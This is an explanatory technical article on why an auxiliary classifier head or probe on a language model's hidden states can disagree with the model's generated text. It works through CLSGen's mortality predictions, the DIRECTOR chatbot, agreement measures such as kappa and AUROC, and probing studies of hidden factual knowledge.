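# When an auxiliary classifier head and a language model's generated text disagree

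## How one language model can give two answers

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers can also attach a small classifier, called a head, to the numbers the network computes internally and train it to answer a question with a label or a probability. The model then gives two answers, which sometimes conflict. For example, the model might write that a patient will survive while the classifier gives an 80% probability of death. Such a conflict is a *head–text disagreement*.

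One reason to add a classifier is that a written answer carries no dependable probability, which a doctor may want. *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to give both a probability of death and a written explanation for a hospital discharge note. Other researchers use classifiers to catch factual errors or to look for cases where a model's text contradicts its internal state. Which answer to act on depends on where the two answers come from.

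### One vector, two readouts

As the network processes a text, each layer computes a vector at each token position, called the *hidden state* and written $h$. In a working model, this vector has hundreds or thousands of entries. The model generates text from the last layer's hidden state. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) describe the step from vector to text as a classification problem in which the model uses everything written so far to assign a probability to each token in a vocabulary on the order of 10,000.

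The *language-model head* carries out this step. It is a matrix with one row of weights, $u_i$, for every token $i$. The score of a token, its logit, is the inner product of its row with the hidden state, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) sets out. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{u_j \cdot h}}$$

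A classifier for a yes-or-no question needs only one weight vector $w$ and one constant $b$. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Some designs replace the single weighted sum with a small network. The language-model head and the classifier are both *readouts*, which are procedures for extracting an answer from the model.

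The two heads can disagree even when they read the same hidden state. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$. The language-model head has weights $(1, 0)$ for the token "true" and $(0, 1)$ for the token "false", so the logits are 2 and 1, and the softmax gives "true" a probability of 73%. The classifier has $w = (1, -3)$ and $b = 0$, so its weighted sum is $2 - 3 = -1$, and the sigmoid gives "true" a probability of 27%.

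Both readouts work correctly, but they apply different thresholds to the same vector. With two tokens, the softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the logits, so the text favours "true" whenever the first number exceeds the second, while the classifier favours "true" only when the first number exceeds three times the second. Both favour "true" at $(4, 1)$ and "false" at $(1, 2)$, but they conflict for about 15% of all directions, including that of $(2, 1)$.

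The weights differ because the language-model head was trained to predict what people write, while the classifier was trained on labels for truth. Suppose the second number grows when a claim resembles a popular misconception. People repeat misconceptions, so training would lead the language-model head to count that number only mildly against "true", but would lead the classifier to count it strongly. Settling which readout is right about this particular claim requires a label, because the arithmetic can't show it.

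*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports that a language model assigned high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, but a linear classifier on the model's hidden states favoured "no".

The language-model head also has to serve every type of question, so it can't be adjusted to suit just one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) splits the final hidden state into an average over prompts of one kind and each prompt's deviation from that average. The average favours some tokens whatever the facts of the question, and one of them can outscore the right answer even when the state contains decodable evidence for that answer. A classifier fitted to one type of question can learn a constant $b$ that cancels this effect of the average.

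*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a way to measure the contributions of the hidden state and the language-model head separately. The method holds a hidden state fixed and decodes it with the head from a different point in the model's training. Any change in the output then comes from the head alone. A linear classifier on the same state measures how much information about the task the state encodes, whether or not the model's own head decodes it.

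### Auxiliary heads and probes

An *auxiliary head* is a classifier that trains together with the model. Training minimises a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + \lambda L_{\text{class}}$$

The generation loss $L_{\text{gen}}$ is large when the language-model head gives a low probability to the token that comes next. The classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$ is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the correct label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss. Training adjusts the layers that the two heads share to reduce both losses, so both tasks shape the hidden states. *Correction Focused Language Model Training for Speech Recognition* (Ma, Liu and Kalinli, 2023) uses a loss of this form to train a model that generates sentences and also marks the words that a speech recogniser is likely to get wrong.

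The combined training loss has no term that compares the head's output with the generated text. If the two agree, it is because both fitted the same labels. Training can lower both the classification loss and the generation loss while the head and the text still contradict each other on individual cases. Dropping the generation loss is worse, since Yoon and colleagues found that the text then eventually decays into gibberish.

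A *probe* is a classifier fitted to the hidden states of a model whose weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points. Because training a probe doesn't change the network, they drew the connection between the two as a diode, an electrical component that lets current through in only one direction. One of the networks they studied, Inception v3, also had an auxiliary branch that contributed to the network's training.

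The distinction affects what a disagreement can show. If a probe succeeds, the model was already computing the relevant information before the probe was trained, but an auxiliary head may succeed because the classification loss led the model to compute it.

Probes also have limits. Their accuracy depends heavily on the layer. In ResNet-50, another image network, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 94% of images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Later layers get all their information about the image from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more of it, but they contain it in a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe's failure at one layer therefore does not prove that the information is missing there. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) concludes that probes can indicate what a representation encodes, or what someone can easily extract from it, and adds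 that the researcher must choose which property to test in advance. Liu and colleagues caution that a probe can find a feature that the model never uses to produce its output.

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) adds a classifier head to a chatbot of 400 million parameters, so that the classifier head and the language-model head share one network. For every candidate next token, the classifier head estimates the probability that the reply stays acceptable, for instance free of abuse. The system raises this probability to an adjustable power, multiplies it by the language-model head's probability for the token, and chooses the next token from the results. A token with a high language-model probability therefore becomes unlikely to be chosen if the classifier head gives it a very low probability. On toxic prompts, a separate safety classifier rated 90% of the system's replies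 safe, compared with 61% of the original chatbot's. In a human check of 150 replies from each, 107 of the system's replies were safe, compared with 54 of the original chatbot's.

Arora and colleagues also trained the classifier head on a frozen network, which effectively makes it a probe. The safety figure fell from 90% to 78%. On a second task, avoiding self-contradiction, freezing the network lowered the figure only from 92.1% to 91.4%. Ma and colleagues likewise saw no significant difference when their model only had to predict recognition errors. So joint training sometimes gives a much better classifier, but not always. It also made the DIRECTOR language-model head slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Arora and colleagues suggest this is probably because the two tasks compete for the same weights.

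One of DIRECTOR's heads estimates how likely a word is, and the other estimates whether it is acceptable. Having both is useful because they can disagree. Disagreement becomes a problem when a head's output and the generated text are supposed to be answers to the same question.

### Before the answer or after it

In the two-number example, both readouts used the same vector, but in real systems they often use different ones. The head in CLSGen takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The *verbalized label*, the class that the model names in its text, comes after a whole explanation. Every token of the explanation affects the hidden states that follow, so the model produces the label from a different vector. The label may differ from the head's output because the explanation brought out something relevant or because it introduced an error.

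The prompt alone determines the head's output, but a system that samples its tokens at random can write a different explanation on each run. The same head output can then match the label in the generated text on one run and contradict it on the next.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a head to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model can answer a given question correctly. They drew 30 answers to each question, used the share of correct ones as the target, and fine-tuned the whole model along with the head. The head reads the last token of the question, so it makes its estimate before the model generates an answer. The probe in *Cognitive Dissonance* instead uses the hidden state after both the question and a candidate answer, whereas the model's probability for that answer comes from the state after the question alone.

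Even two parts of the same text can depend on hidden states at different positions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that intervening on the hidden state just before an answer, which produces the answer's first token, had no causal effect on the confidence the model then stated. That confidence depended on a position after the answer.

### What counts as the text

The text side of a comparison is less simple than it looks, because researchers use at least four different readouts for it.

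1. *The written answer.* A system may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In the two-number example, greedy decoding always writes "true", and random sampling writes "false" 27% of the time.
2. *Token probabilities.* *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Long answers score low under this rule, so some researchers take the geometric mean instead: for two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. With multiple-choice questions, the first token is often enough. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes the raw probability of an answer letter from its share of the probability on all the answer letters. If "A" has 0.3, "B" has 0.1 and the rest lies on other words, the raw figure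 for "A" is 0.3 and the normalised one is 0.75. Neither measures the final answer that a model reaches after reasoning at length.
3. *P(True).* Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with its own proposed answer, ask whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false, and take the probability of "(A)".
4. *Verbalized confidence.* The model writes down how sure it is, for example "80%".

These readouts can contradict one another even without a classifier. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token probabilities with written answers in six chat models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The two differed on 9% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and on 51% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch reached 66%. Many replies opened with a word such as "Sure" or refused to answer, so the first token revealed little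 about the choice. First-token scoring also underestimated the models' accuracy. The small Llama model scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by its written answers.

Those models are old, but the fault is in the measurement, and current software still has it. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quoted a multiple-choice question to a model and asked it to forecast how many readers out of a hundred would answer correctly. The scoring program compared the probabilities of the permitted numbers at the first token of the reply, but at that point the Qwen3 models were about to answer the quoted question themselves. In one case the letter "A" had a probability of practically 1, and all five permitted numbers together had about five in a trillion. The program rescaled the numbers' probabilities to sum to one and returned a normal-looking forecast.

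### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Three measures recur in this research.

*AUROC* is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten doesn't change it.

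*Cohen's kappa* measures how well two sets of labels agree, after correcting for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose a head and a text each label 90 of 100 patients "survives" and 10 "dies", and they agree on 90 patients. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on 82 patients on average, so kappa is only $0.08/0.18 = 0.44$. The correction matters for rare outcomes because two readouts can agree nearly all the time by giving the common answer.

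*Calibration error* is the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the gap is 20 percentage points. The usual summary is expected calibration error, the average gap across bins of predictions with similar confidence. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

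Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much these measures depend on the choice of readout. They fixed the answers of five open models on four question sets, along with each answer's verbalized confidence, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they computed its token probability. Token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Verbalized confidence scored 0.702, so it did better than token probability only when the answer followed a bare question. The average calibration error was almost the same in both cases (0.309 and 0.308), but the token scores were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt.

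Guo and colleagues found an even larger difference with P(True). The library lm-polygraph takes the probability of the word "True" at a position where Qwen3 models tend to write a letter. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.473, slightly worse than guessing. Supplying the opening words of the reply and comparing the labels "(A)" and "(B)" raised the AUROC to 0.868. Comparing "True" with "False" at the original position gave 0.860.

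To show that a classifier beats the text, researchers therefore need to compare it with a strong *output baseline*, the best prediction that someone can make from the text and token probabilities without reading hidden states. On that trivia test, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would far outperform a baseline of 0.473 but fall short of one at 0.868.

Researchers explain disagreement between the classifier head and the text in three main ways. The first is that the model's hidden states contain correct information that the classifier detects but the text doesn't express. The second is that the classifier adds little, because a good baseline built from the model's output captures nearly everything the classifier detects. The third, which Liu and colleagues reached by sorting disagreements into types, is that the classifier and the text are both partial readouts of the model's internal information,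 and each is more accurate than the other on some questions.

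## How often jointly trained heads and text disagree

Few papers report how often a jointly trained head disagrees with the same model's text. Most give the accuracy of each output separately, or of only one. The most detailed agreement figures come from CLSGen, the system that predicts death from hospital discharge notes. For death within 30 days, they imply that the head and the text disagree on roughly 1% of all patients, but on more than half of the patients for whom at least one of them predicts death.

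### How CLSGen produces its two answers

Yoon and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. In two of them, the model predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days or within 90 days of leaving hospital, using the LCD benchmark of about 50,000 discharge notes. In the third, it decides whether the abstract of a medical paper supports a claim from a clinical trial, using the 1,970 pairs of claims and abstracts in CliniFact.

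The model learns to write explanations from examples generated by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek read each note and produced an explanation and a label, up to five times. Yoon and colleagues kept the first explanation that came with the correct label, and dropped the note from training if all five attempts failed.

This filter mostly removes patients who died. On the development set, used to choose settings, it dropped 138 of the 302 patients who died within 30 days and 101 of the 7,203 who survived. The share of deaths fell from 4.0% to 2.3%. Some of the dropped deaths were probably unpredictable. Yoon and colleagues imagine a stable patient who dies in a car crash on the way home, and point out that forcing a model to explain such a death from the note might only add noise. But the filter would also drop patients whose notes contained warning signs that the explaining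 model missed. Both heads therefore train on few hard cases, where one might expect them to disagree.

Each training example consists of an instruction, the note, a question, the word "Reasoning:", the explanation, and a last line such as "Classification: 1:death". The head is a small two-layer network. Training weights the generation and classification losses equally, and both adjust the same small set of parameters, which Yoon and colleagues added to the model's attention layers. The model doesn't receive the head's probability as input when it writes its explanation for a new patient.

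The head ranks patients fairly well but predicts death for few of them. Its AUROC for 30-day mortality is 0.859, almost the same as the 0.858 of a much simpler neural network trained from scratch on the notes. When Yoon and colleagues counted every probability above 50% as a prediction of death, 56% of the patients the head flagged died, but they made up only 14% of all deaths. If 4% of the test patients died, as in the development set, the head flagged only about 1% of patients.

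### Why the two agreement measures differ

Yoon and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. For Cohen's kappa, they converted the head's probability into a label and compared it with the label in the text. They also introduced *AUROC-Alignment*, which is AUROC calculated with the text's label instead of the true outcome. It is the chance that the head gives a higher probability of death to a random patient whom the text labels "death" than to a random patient whom the text labels "alive". It doesn't measure accuracy, so a head and a text that made identical mistakes would get a perfect score.

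| | Death within 30 days | Death within 90 days | CliniFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC-Alignment | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.989 |
| Kappa, threshold of 50% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Kappa, tuned threshold | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Explanation implies a different label from the one written | 0.03% | 0.18% | 4.8% |
| No readable label in the text | 0.09% | 2.4% | 0% |

An invented example shows how an AUROC-Alignment of 0.98 can occur with a kappa of 0.6. Suppose the head and the text each flag 10 of 1,000 patients, and 6 patients are on both lists. They disagree on 8 patients, which is only 0.8% of the total but more than half of the 14 patients flagged by either one. Two random lists of 10 would agree on 98.02% of patients on average, and these agree on 99.2%, so kappa is $(0.992 - 0.9802)/(1 - 0.9802)$, or about 0.60.

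Now suppose that the head ranks the 6 shared patients at the top, and ranks the other 4 patients whom the text flagged at 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th out of 1,000. Pairing each patient the text flagged with each one it didn't gives 9,900 pairs. The head ranks the unflagged patient higher in only 166 of them, so AUROC-Alignment is 0.983. The flagged patient ranked 80th is still above 92% of the others, so this patient barely lowers the score. Yet the head may give this patient a 5% chance of death while the text predicts death.

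Yoon and colleagues report no raw rate of disagreement, but their kappa allows an estimate. When both readouts flag few patients, chance agreement on the flagged ones is negligible, and kappa is close to

$$\kappa \approx \frac{2B}{H + T}$$

where $H$ is the number of patients the head flags, $T$ the number the text flags, and $B$ the number on both lists. The readouts disagree on $H + T - 2B$ of the $H + T - B$ patients flagged by either, and this share works out to $(2 - 2\kappa)/(2 - \kappa)$. It doesn't depend on how many patients the text flags, which the paper leaves out. For a kappa of 0.607, the share is 56%.

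As a fraction of all patients, the disagreement is much smaller. If the head flags 1% of patients, this kappa implies that the head and the text disagree on between 0.6% and 1.3% of all patients, or roughly 40 to 100 of the 7,568 in the test set. The estimate is rough because this number is so small and each task has only one reported result. The 90-day task has nearly the same kappa, so the head and the text disagree on about the same share of flagged patients there.

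CliniFact's labels are more evenly balanced. The head's reported precision and recall imply that it judged 108 of the 394 test claims to be supported. Given a kappa of 0.87, it disagreed with the text on about 20 claims, or 5%. This overall rate is higher than on the mortality tasks, despite the higher kappa, but the disagreements make up only about one in six of the claims that either readout judged to be supported.

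Yoon and colleagues attribute the mortality results partly to kappa itself, because it depends on the threshold that turns a probability into a label. A poor threshold can lower kappa. For example, if the text flagged exactly the 20 patients whom the head ranked highest, but the head's threshold admitted only the top 10, AUROC-Alignment would be 1 and kappa would be 0.66. Lowering the threshold to admit all 20 would remove the disagreement.

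Yoon and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest kappa on the development set and applied it to the test set, but this barely helped. Kappa rose from 0.607 to 0.619 for 30-day mortality and fell slightly for 90-day mortality. A threshold tuned on so few flagged patients may transfer imperfectly, but if the threshold were the main problem, tuning it should have produced a clear gain. It seems more likely that the head and the text often flag different patients as most at risk.

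Agreement measures also leave out patients whose generated text contains no readable label. On the 90-day task, these patients made up 2.4% of the test set, or about 180 people. The head still gives a probability for them, but there is no written prediction to compare it with.

### Whose answer the explanation supports

A doctor given a probability and an explanation will probably assume that the explanation gives reasons for that probability. Yoon and colleagues checked the explanations by giving each one, without its label, to another language model and asking which label the explanation implied. For 30-day mortality, the implied label differed from the written one in 0.03% of cases, or about two patients. They call this strong evidence that the explanation matches the "actual classification result".

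The evidence supports this only if "classification result" means the label in the text. The probability comes from the head, which disagrees with that label for dozens of patients. Since the explanation nearly always agrees with the label, it must contradict the head in nearly all of these cases. If the head gives a patient a 60% chance of dying and the label is "alive", the doctor sees that 60% next to a fluent explanation of why the patient will survive. This can happen for more than half of the patients whom either the head or the text flags, and the prediction matters most for these patients.

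On CliniFact, the explanation itself is less reliable. It implied a different label from the written one for 4.8% of claims, about as often as the head disagreed with the written label. If the two kinds of disagreement occurred on different claims, the explanation would conflict with the head on nearly 10% of all claims.

The close agreement between the explanation and the label is unsurprising. The model writes the label immediately after the explanation, and the filter kept only explanations that came with the correct label, so the model had little chance to learn to write an explanation that supported a different label. Such agreement is also weak evidence that the answer is right. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four models to assess mammograms and give a one-sentence reason. On a standard scale of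 how suspicious an image looks, the answer and the reason mostly agreed, but both were wrong in 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. The reason was correct and the answer wrong in fewer than 5% of cases.

The way in which Yoon and colleagues chose the final version of CLSGen also affects the agreement figures. They saved the model after each pass through the training data (an epoch) and gave every saved version a quality score:

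$$S = z(\text{AUROC}) + z(\text{AUROC-Alignment}) + z(\kappa)$$

The function $z$ puts the three measures on a common scale. Two of the three terms reward agreement between the head and the text, and the third rewards accuracy. The version after the fifth epoch scored highest on both mortality tasks. This selection used the development set, so the test results still fairly measure the chosen model. But someone who trains the same architecture and picks the most accurate version could well see less agreement.

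### Training the head alone

CLSGen's generation loss helps keep the text consistent with the classifier head as well as readable. In a preliminary experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained a model with the classification loss alone and tracked the kappa between its classifier head and its text. Kappa fell from the start of training, but the text turned into gibberish only after the eleventh epoch, so readable text doesn't show that the two outputs still agree. Agreement probably fell because the classification loss changes the hidden states in whatever way helps the classifier head, and without a generation loss nothing keeps them suited to the language-model head.

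Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, trained small Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, using only a classification head that scores each candidate answer. One test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short description. They also took an answer from the same trained model's language-model head by comparing the probabilities it gave to the four endings. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the classification head was right on 90.8% of the questions and the language-model head on 59.2%.

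Two accuracies like these limit how often the two readouts can disagree. When they give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. It also can't be lower than the difference between their accuracies. On HellaSwag, the two heads therefore disagreed on between 32% and 50% of the questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, the accuracies were 85.0% and 70.2%, so the heads disagreed on between 15% and 45% of the questions.

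The model could have given most of these answers in text if it had been trained to do so. When Sood and Savelka trained another copy to write the letter of the correct ending, it scored 89.3% on HellaSwag, 1.5 percentage points below the classification head. This training mainly improved the readout it used. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 93.9% by its letters, but 68.3% when Sood and Savelka compared the probabilities of the full endings. Both figures come from the language-model head, so a model can contradict itself on at least a quarter of the questions even without a classifier.

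### Models that report accuracy but not disagreement

The same limits are much less informative for jointly trained models whose two outputs are about equally accurate. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Pang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to recognise actions in videos, such as "add onion", both with a classification head and in text. On CrossTask, a set of instructional videos, the head was right on 81.6% of frames and the text on 81.5%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from almost no frames to 37% of them. On EPIC-Kitchens-100, which has thousands of narrowly defined kitchen actions, the accuracies were 34.8% and 32.1%, so the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

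Pang and colleagues did look at individual cases on a third dataset, COIN. Their diagram uses areas to show how often each combination of right and wrong outputs occurred, but they give no rate of disagreement. In most cases all the outputs were right. In some the head was right and the text wrong, and in others the reverse.

Pang and colleagues also found that many of the text's mistakes arise because labels such as "add onion" and "add rice" share words, which makes them easy to confuse when a model writes them one token at a time. They tested this with separately trained models and measured F1, which is high only if a system finds most of the actions and raises few false alarms. On the kitchen videos, the text model scored 16.7 out of 100 and the head model 23.2. Replacing each piece of a label with a random token made no difference as long as a repeated word such as "add" always became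 the same token. When they replaced every occurrence independently, so that the labels no longer had tokens in common, the text model's score rose to 23.0. At least on this task, then, a head and a text may disagree because the labels share tokens, even if the model represents the video equally well for both.

Giving the head the text as input is an easy way to make the two agree. When Pang and colleagues placed the head after the written label instead of before it, the head's scores became identical to the text's on two of three datasets, and its F1 on the kitchen videos dropped from 23.6 to 17.1. The written label was always correct during training, so the head learned to copy it, and in use it copied the model's mistakes too.

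*MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model with a similar order of steps. A reward model scores another model's outputs so that training can favour the better ones. This one writes a critique of a response, and a scoring head then uses the critique to compute the score. The head is trained on reference critiques based on human annotations, but in use it gets the model's own critiques. An error in the critique can therefore pass into the score, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

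*Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for edited images that learns to write critiques during training but normally produces only a score. Users can turn the critique back on to diagnose problems without affecting the score. The benchmark results measure only the score's accuracy, so they can't show how often a critique would contradict it.

Training on critiques affects the score through the shared layers. The score's accuracy on one benchmark was 79.2% without critiques and 85.1% with them. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the critiques, so that each image came with a critique of some other image, accuracy fell to 68.3%. Training text that contradicts the labels can therefore make the head worse, even if nobody reads the text.

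Some systems generate no text after training, so the head has nothing to disagree with. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) describes a classifier that learns from written reasoning but predicts with only its classification head.

The harmful-meme detector in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *KID*, is closer to CLSGen because it produces both outputs in use. It writes a label such as "This meme is harmful", computes class probabilities with a head, and takes its final decision from the head. Joint training raised accuracy on Hateful Memes, a standard benchmark, to 83.9%, from 78.6% for a model that only writes the label. But these figures come from two different models, so they don't limit how often head and text could disagree within either one. The main results don't include the accuracy of the joint model's text or how often that text contradicts the head.

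Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the text as helping the head. In one example, a meme connects Corona beer with the coronavirus, and they write that the generated text enabled the head to identify the beer company as the target. But the head takes the hidden state at the end of the input, before the model generates its label, so the label can't have influenced the head's answer, although training on such labels may have.

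*Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues, 2025), a clinical screening study, also compares separate models. The researchers trained language models to detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture, with one copy of each model writing the label and another using a classification head. For MedAlpaca 7B, F1 on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.06 with the written label and 0.82 with the head. At 0.06, the written labels identified at most two of the 35 impaired speakers in the test set. The researchers suspect that the model had trouble producing the right label token. The written label did better for the other four models they tested both ways. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, it scored 0.83 and the head scored 0.73. A head is therefore not always more accurate than a written label, though small differences are weak evidence with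 only 71 people in the test set. Because the heads and written labels came from separately trained copies, the comparison can't show how often one model's head and text would disagree.

*LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a content-moderation system, reports how often two kinds of classifier head disagree. One head judges whether a text is unsafe, and the others judge whether it belongs to particular categories of harm. The general head flagged a text that none of the category heads flagged in about 4% of cases, and the reverse happened in less than 1%. The developers kept the general head anyway because training with it made the category heads more accurate.

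## The view that the classifier knows more than the text says

On this view, a model can compute the right answer but write the wrong one, and a classifier that reads the hidden states can recover what the text leaves out. The best evidence comes from probes because training a probe, unlike training an auxiliary head, doesn't change what the network computes.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made the most careful case for this view, using factual questions. They started by defining what would demonstrate that a model encodes truths missing from its answers. Earlier researchers had reported signs of this without such a definition.

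### Knowledge as a ranking

A single written answer is a poor test of knowledge. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so it can end on a wrong answer even when a correct one has a higher total probability. Gekhman and colleagues instead score many candidate answers to the same question and count how often a correct one beats a wrong one. Let $C$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones, and $S(q,a)$ the score that some readout gives to answer $a$. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to that readout, is

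$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in C} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so $K$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the readout ranks correctly. It is much like an AUROC computed within one question. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave these scores to six candidates:

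| Candidate | Correct | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K$, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly, and its tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" does not count as correct. The probe ranks all eight correctly.

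But the probe also gives every candidate a probability below 50%, so using it as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual threshold would mean rejecting all six answers, including the two correct ones. A perfect $K$ means that the probe ranks the answers correctly, not that it reliably classifies a particular answer as true or false.

Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

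### Facts the models never wrote

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a record label, because such answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. The models had to answer from memory. For each question, the researchers collected one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. The reference answer was missing from these for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

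They tried three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), here the probability of the word "True". They dropped verbalized confidence after it did poorly in early tests. The internal score came from a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model answers correctly. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the correct example and sampled more answers until they found a wrong one.

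The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four types of question. P(True) was the best external score in every case, and the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher, a relative gap like that between 0.5 and 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it in any sample. Such an answer must be very unlikely, since one with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time.

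A probe that only tracked likelihood could not have produced this result, because it would have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom. The probe could have learned to track likelihood from its training data, where the correct examples were greedy answers, which tend to be likely, and the wrong ones came from random sampling.

One plausible explanation is that recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. When the model writes, it starts from the question alone. The probe uses a hidden state computed from both the question and a candidate answer, so facts that the model associates with the name "Volvo Buses" can contribute. Gekhman and colleagues compare the failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. P(True) has the same advantage because the model processes the candidate before judging it, and this probably helps P(True) beat the other external scores. Recognition therefore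 can't explain the probe's remaining lead over P(True).

Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score also improved accuracy a little. It was right on 23.7% of the questions, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding (a relative gain of 12%) and 22.3% for choosing the most probable sample. Gemma had the widest gap in $K$ but gained the least, from 22.7% to 23.7%, so a large gap in $K$ doesn't guarantee a large gain in accuracy.

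The gain was limited because the model often never produced the right answer, and because the probe often failed to choose it when the model did. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe missed a correct sample on about a fifth of all questions. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe's choice was right on 32.0% of the questions.

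### Which token the probe reads

A probe's advantage depends heavily on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models write free-form answers on ten datasets and trained linear probes to detect the wrong ones. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The researchers call such words the exact answer tokens, and compared probes on these tokens with probes on the last token of the reply.

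The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns (Winobias), and math problems. The output column shows the best of several scores based on token probabilities or P(True).

| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe at end of reply | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
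| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

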